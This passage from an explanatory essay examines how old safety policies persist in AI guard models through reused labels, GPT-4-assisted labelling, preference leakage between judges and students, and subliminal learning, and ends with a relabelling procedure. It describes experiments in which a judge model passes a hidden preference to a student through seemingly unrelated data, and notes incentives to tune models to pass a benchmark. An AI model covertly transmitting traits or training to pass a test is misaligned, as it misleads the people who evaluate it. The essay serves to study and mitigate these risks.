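A developer can also reuse a dataset but replace its labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels existing safety datasets in two phases, with people adjudicating, to build its GuardZoo collection.

### Models as labellers

GPT-4 supplied most of the labels in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the guard model WildGuard. Nvidia then used WildGuard as the standard for choosing models to label its own dataset, Aegis2.0. GPT-4's judgments about which responses are harmful could therefore have influenced Aegis2.0, first through WildGuard and then through the models Nvidia chose.

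The voting models for Qwen3Guard all came from the Qwen family, so they may share blind spots. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which concerns models that reason about images, instead used a vote among models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba. Using models from different developers should cancel out some of each company's peculiarities, but it can't remove a tendency that all three models share.

GPT-4 both suggested and inspected the labels in Peking University's successor to BeaverTails. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, which 28 full-time raters labelled for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. GPT-4 first proposed a label for each pair and explained its reasoning, and a rater then accepted or changed the label. GPT-4 also inspected 20% of each finished batch, and the raters had to redo the whole batch if fewer than 80% of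 those labels passed. Only batches that passed went on to human inspectors, who sampled 10%, and then to the researchers.

This procedure penalizes raters for disagreeing with GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4's view of drugs is out of date, and the raters correctly overrule it on a quarter of a batch. If GPT-4 then judges the batch by the same outdated view, only about 75% of the labels pass, so the raters have to start again. They would soon learn to accept its suggestions.

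Ji and colleagues had good reasons for using GPT-4. Human annotators had labeled inconsistently even after extensive training, and human inspectors had become the project's main bottleneck. GPT-4 also agreed with the researchers on 86.2% of labels, compared with 83.8% for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers and GPT-4 agreed on 82.3%, but they would probably have agreed less often if the raters' interface had not shown GPT-4's label and reasoning.

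### Base models trained under an old grader

If the Qwen Team built its next guard model on the chatbot it trained with guard-model verdicts, the old verdicts could influence the new grader even if every label were new. There seems to be no public record of a developer doing exactly this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard may come close, because OpenAI built it from chat models that had been through safety training, presumably with the help of graders.

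A reward model can keep some of its base model's values, so it is worth checking whether a new grader has inherited any. Inherited values would be harder to spot than old labels, because the new guideline and the new labels would both look fine.

### Shared categories and benchmarks

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a list of hazard categories that Meta adopted for later versions of Llama Guard. A shared list makes graders easier to compare and saves each company from writing its own. But if a harm is missing from the list, many developers may leave it out, and a developer who adds it gets no credit on a benchmark built from the list.

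Graders also score higher on a benchmark when they agree with the people who labelled it. Ji and colleagues at Peking University trained a guard model on their data and compared it with older tools, apparently on labels from the same project. Their model agreed with the labels on 93% of items, Llama Guard 2 on 88% and the original Llama Guard on 78%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 5% of the items labelled unsafe, although 96% of the items it flagged were labelled unsafe. The researchers say OpenAI's tool filtered five major categories of content, while their dataset had 19, including copyright and white-collar crime. Some of the gap must reflect this difference in policy, so a customer who bought the highest-scoring tool would also be adopting the team's policy.

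Benchmarks also differ in what they label unsafe. To calculate Qwen3Guard's average score, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* counts "controversial" items as either safe or unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gives the better result. An operator can't do this with live traffic because the correct labels aren't known in advance.

A finished grader can become a benchmark. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical models that handle text and images, uses Qwen3Guard to judge their general safety. Qwen3Guard's developers trained it as a general-purpose guard, but in this study its policy helps determine how safe a medical model looks. If developers of medical models adopt the same test, they will have a reason to train their models to pass it.

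### Experiments on related models

No published experiment seems to have followed a safety policy through several generations of graders. The nearest evidence concerns judges of general answer quality. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs.

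For each student, the researchers calculated

bias = (W_own − W_avg) / W_avg

W_own is the student's win rate according to the judge it learned from, and W_avg is the average of its win rates from the two judges. The preference leakage score is the average bias for the two students. If two students are evenly matched and each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins, the score is 24%.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The researchers then used the first of these pairs to test more distant relationships:

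| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

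In the second and third rows, a student of the judge wrote the answers used to train a new student. The judge favoured this new student almost as strongly as its own direct student. The bias therefore persisted for an extra generation, which is the result most relevant to lock-in. But these figures come from a pair of judges with a strong effect, and the results for the GPT-4o and Llama pair suggest that other combinations might show no effect.

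The 23.6% score came from students that imitated the judge's answers. Students that learned from the judge's comparisons through direct preference optimisation scored 5.2%. Graders usually supply verdicts rather than text to imitate, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. Much of the bias also seems to come from writing style. In a later test with GPT and Gemini, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. A safety verdict should depend less on style, but Li and colleagues also found more bias on subjective questions, and borderline safety cases are often subjective.

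### Subliminal learning

A developer who removes every visible trace of an old policy from the data may still pass some of it on through subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model told to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers, and software discards any output that contains anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

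Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. In one test with Qwen 2.5 7B, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training, but only when the opening instructions matched those used in training. Without any opening instructions, the figure was 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using low-rank adaptation.

Later work suggests that the effect isn't specific to that training method. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed it while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a very small model. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in the control group. Among those students, the median increase in that probability was 35.3 percentage points. Transfer between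 different models was weaker. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% of students were more likely to name the animal than any control, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

A teacher model can pass on a preference by judging training data it didn't write. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write several number lists for each prompt. A judge told to love a particular animal then chose a "better" and a "worse" list. Training on these choices made the student like the animal more, and training on the reversed choices made it like the animal less. In some cases, a second round strengthened the effect. The researchers picked the lists by subtracting a neutral judge's scores from the biased judge's, which isolates the bias much more cleanly than ordinary labelling would.

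*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) is the closest experiment to using a safety grader as a reward. Two small student models wrote lists of nonsense syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored the lists. The students trained only on their own lists and the scores. In 17 of the 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair, the student's preference clearly moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, though, and seldom changed which animal a student named.

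The researchers repeated the test with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In six of 12 combinations, the student's preference had clearly shifted by the end of training, four times towards the judge's trait and twice away from it. The students' choices between descriptions of themselves moved by at most one percentage point.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. Their reward was the probability the judge gave to the student's text, whereas a guard model would usually supply the probability that the text is safe. A developer worried about subliminal transfer can easily use a grader from a different family as a precaution, but outdated labels are much more likely to cause problems.

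### Feedback between people and models

Raters who read a model's suggestions can also help to keep an old policy going. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a similar loop between chatbots and their users. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. People don't realise that the AI's answer already includes their own opinion, so they count it twice. The group settles on a false answer if

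(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The researchers note that real people may trust an AI less when it draws on more people, which would make the condition harder to meet.

They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics tested.

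Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed, and they call it preliminary. In about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could study. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety trended downwards, but only two significantly.

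This study is about users' beliefs and not directly about graders, but the same double counting could easily happen in labelling. If a rater accepts GPT-4's suggestion and the developer treats the match as independent confirmation, the developer has counted GPT-4's opinion twice. A model trained on the label can then make the same suggestion to the next rater.

### How long old labels last

If a developer relabels a random share r of the data in each generation, the share of original labels left after g generations is

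(1 − r)^g

With r at 10%, 59% of the original labels remain after five generations and 35% after ten. If the developer replaces the oldest labels first, 50% remain after five and none after ten.

Most old labels are harmless because the revised policy would give the same answer. Suppose a revision changes the right answer for 8% of Lantern's 10,000 items, and the developer relabels a random 10% of the set. The developer would leave the old labels on about 720 of the 800 affected items, so about 7.2% of the new set would still follow the old policy.

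On the items the revision affected, old labels outnumber new ones nine to one, so the grader will probably learn the old rule. With the same 1,000 new labels, the developer could have corrected all 800 affected items and had 200 left for spot checks.

The test set can hide the failure if its labels are outdated in the same proportion. A grader that follows the new policy perfectly would then score 92.8%, while one that ignores the revision would score 99.2%, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring grader will release one that enforces the old policy.

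Labelling new items with the old grader makes this worse. If Lantern 2.1 has learned the old rule well and labels 4,000 new items, it adds about 320 more labels that contradict the revision.

### Reasons not to be alarmed

Companies change their policies, as Meta did with its content standards and OpenAI with its Model Spec, and each new model gives them a chance to correct old labels. But editing a guideline is quick, and it doesn't change existing labels by itself.

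Operators can also avoid relying on old labels by supplying the policy at run time. Alloula and colleagues give the example of a newsroom, which could allow accurate reporting on violence or drug use that a general chatbot might restrict. Changing such a policy takes almost no effort, but in their tests, many judges barely responded to the change. Not every grader offers this option, either. *TRACE* lists support for custom categories in gpt-oss-safeguard and Nvidia's NemotronGuard, but not in Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or Qwen3Guard.

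Consistency is also valuable because a developer can't tell whether a new chatbot is safer than the last one if the grader changed at the same time, and schools that use Lantern need to know roughly what it will block. Old labels can also help preserve a good rule. If a manager loosened the self-harm policy to meet a launch date, training on thousands of old labels would keep the grader closer to the stricter version.

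These are good arguments for reusing labels, but not for reusing them without checking them. The company in the last example would be safer only by luck, and the same inertia would also make a correction harder. Lock-in is mostly a maintenance problem, and a developer that knows which guideline each label followed can fix much of it in a few days.

### A review procedure

A developer could use the following events as triggers:

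| Event | What to relabel | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|
| A clause of the policy changes | Every item the clause could affect, plus 300 random others | Whoever approved the new clause |
| The team wants to add an outside dataset | A sample from each category, under the team's own guideline | The guideline's author |
| A new model will label data or serve as the base | A fixed set of contested cases | The guideline's author |
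| Complaints or an audit reveal a repeated mistake | All items of that kind | The head of safety, with an expert if the subject needs one |
| A year passes without any of these | 300 random items | The head of safety |

Staff can search by category and keyword for items that a new clause could affect. They can also run a prompted judge with the old and new policies and collect the items on which its verdicts differ. The judge will miss some because it is hard to steer, so the random sample is also necessary. Suppose the search returns 900 candidates, including 700 of Lantern's 800 affected items. The other 9,100 items then contain the 100 it missed. A random sample of 300 from those 9,100 has about a 96% chance of including at least one missed item, in which case staff should widen the search. If staff find no outdated labels in the sample, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than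 1% of the unsearched labels are outdated.

Raters should relabel these items without seeing the old label or a model's suggestion. Staff should correct the test set first, since otherwise they can't measure whether the new training labels have helped.

The person who signs off should read a sample of the changed labels, not just a count, and shouldn't also be responsible for the release date. If the reviewer keeps some labels that conflict with the new clause, perhaps because the clause has a mistake, the record should include the reason.

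A developer should retire a grader when it fails on the rules that have changed, even if its overall score is still high. If Lantern 2.1 correctly judged only 120 of 200 cases built for a revised guideline, down from 178 under the old one, the developer should immediately stop using it to label data or train models. It could keep filtering replies until its replacement is ready, with staff reviewing its verdicts on the affected subjects. The developer should also retire a grader if nobody can find the guideline its raters used, because nobody can then tell which of its labels a revision has made wrong.

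For one release, the developer can run the old and new graders on the same replies to compare safety figures from before and after the change. After that, it should remove the old grader from every script that labels data and keep an archived copy for auditors.
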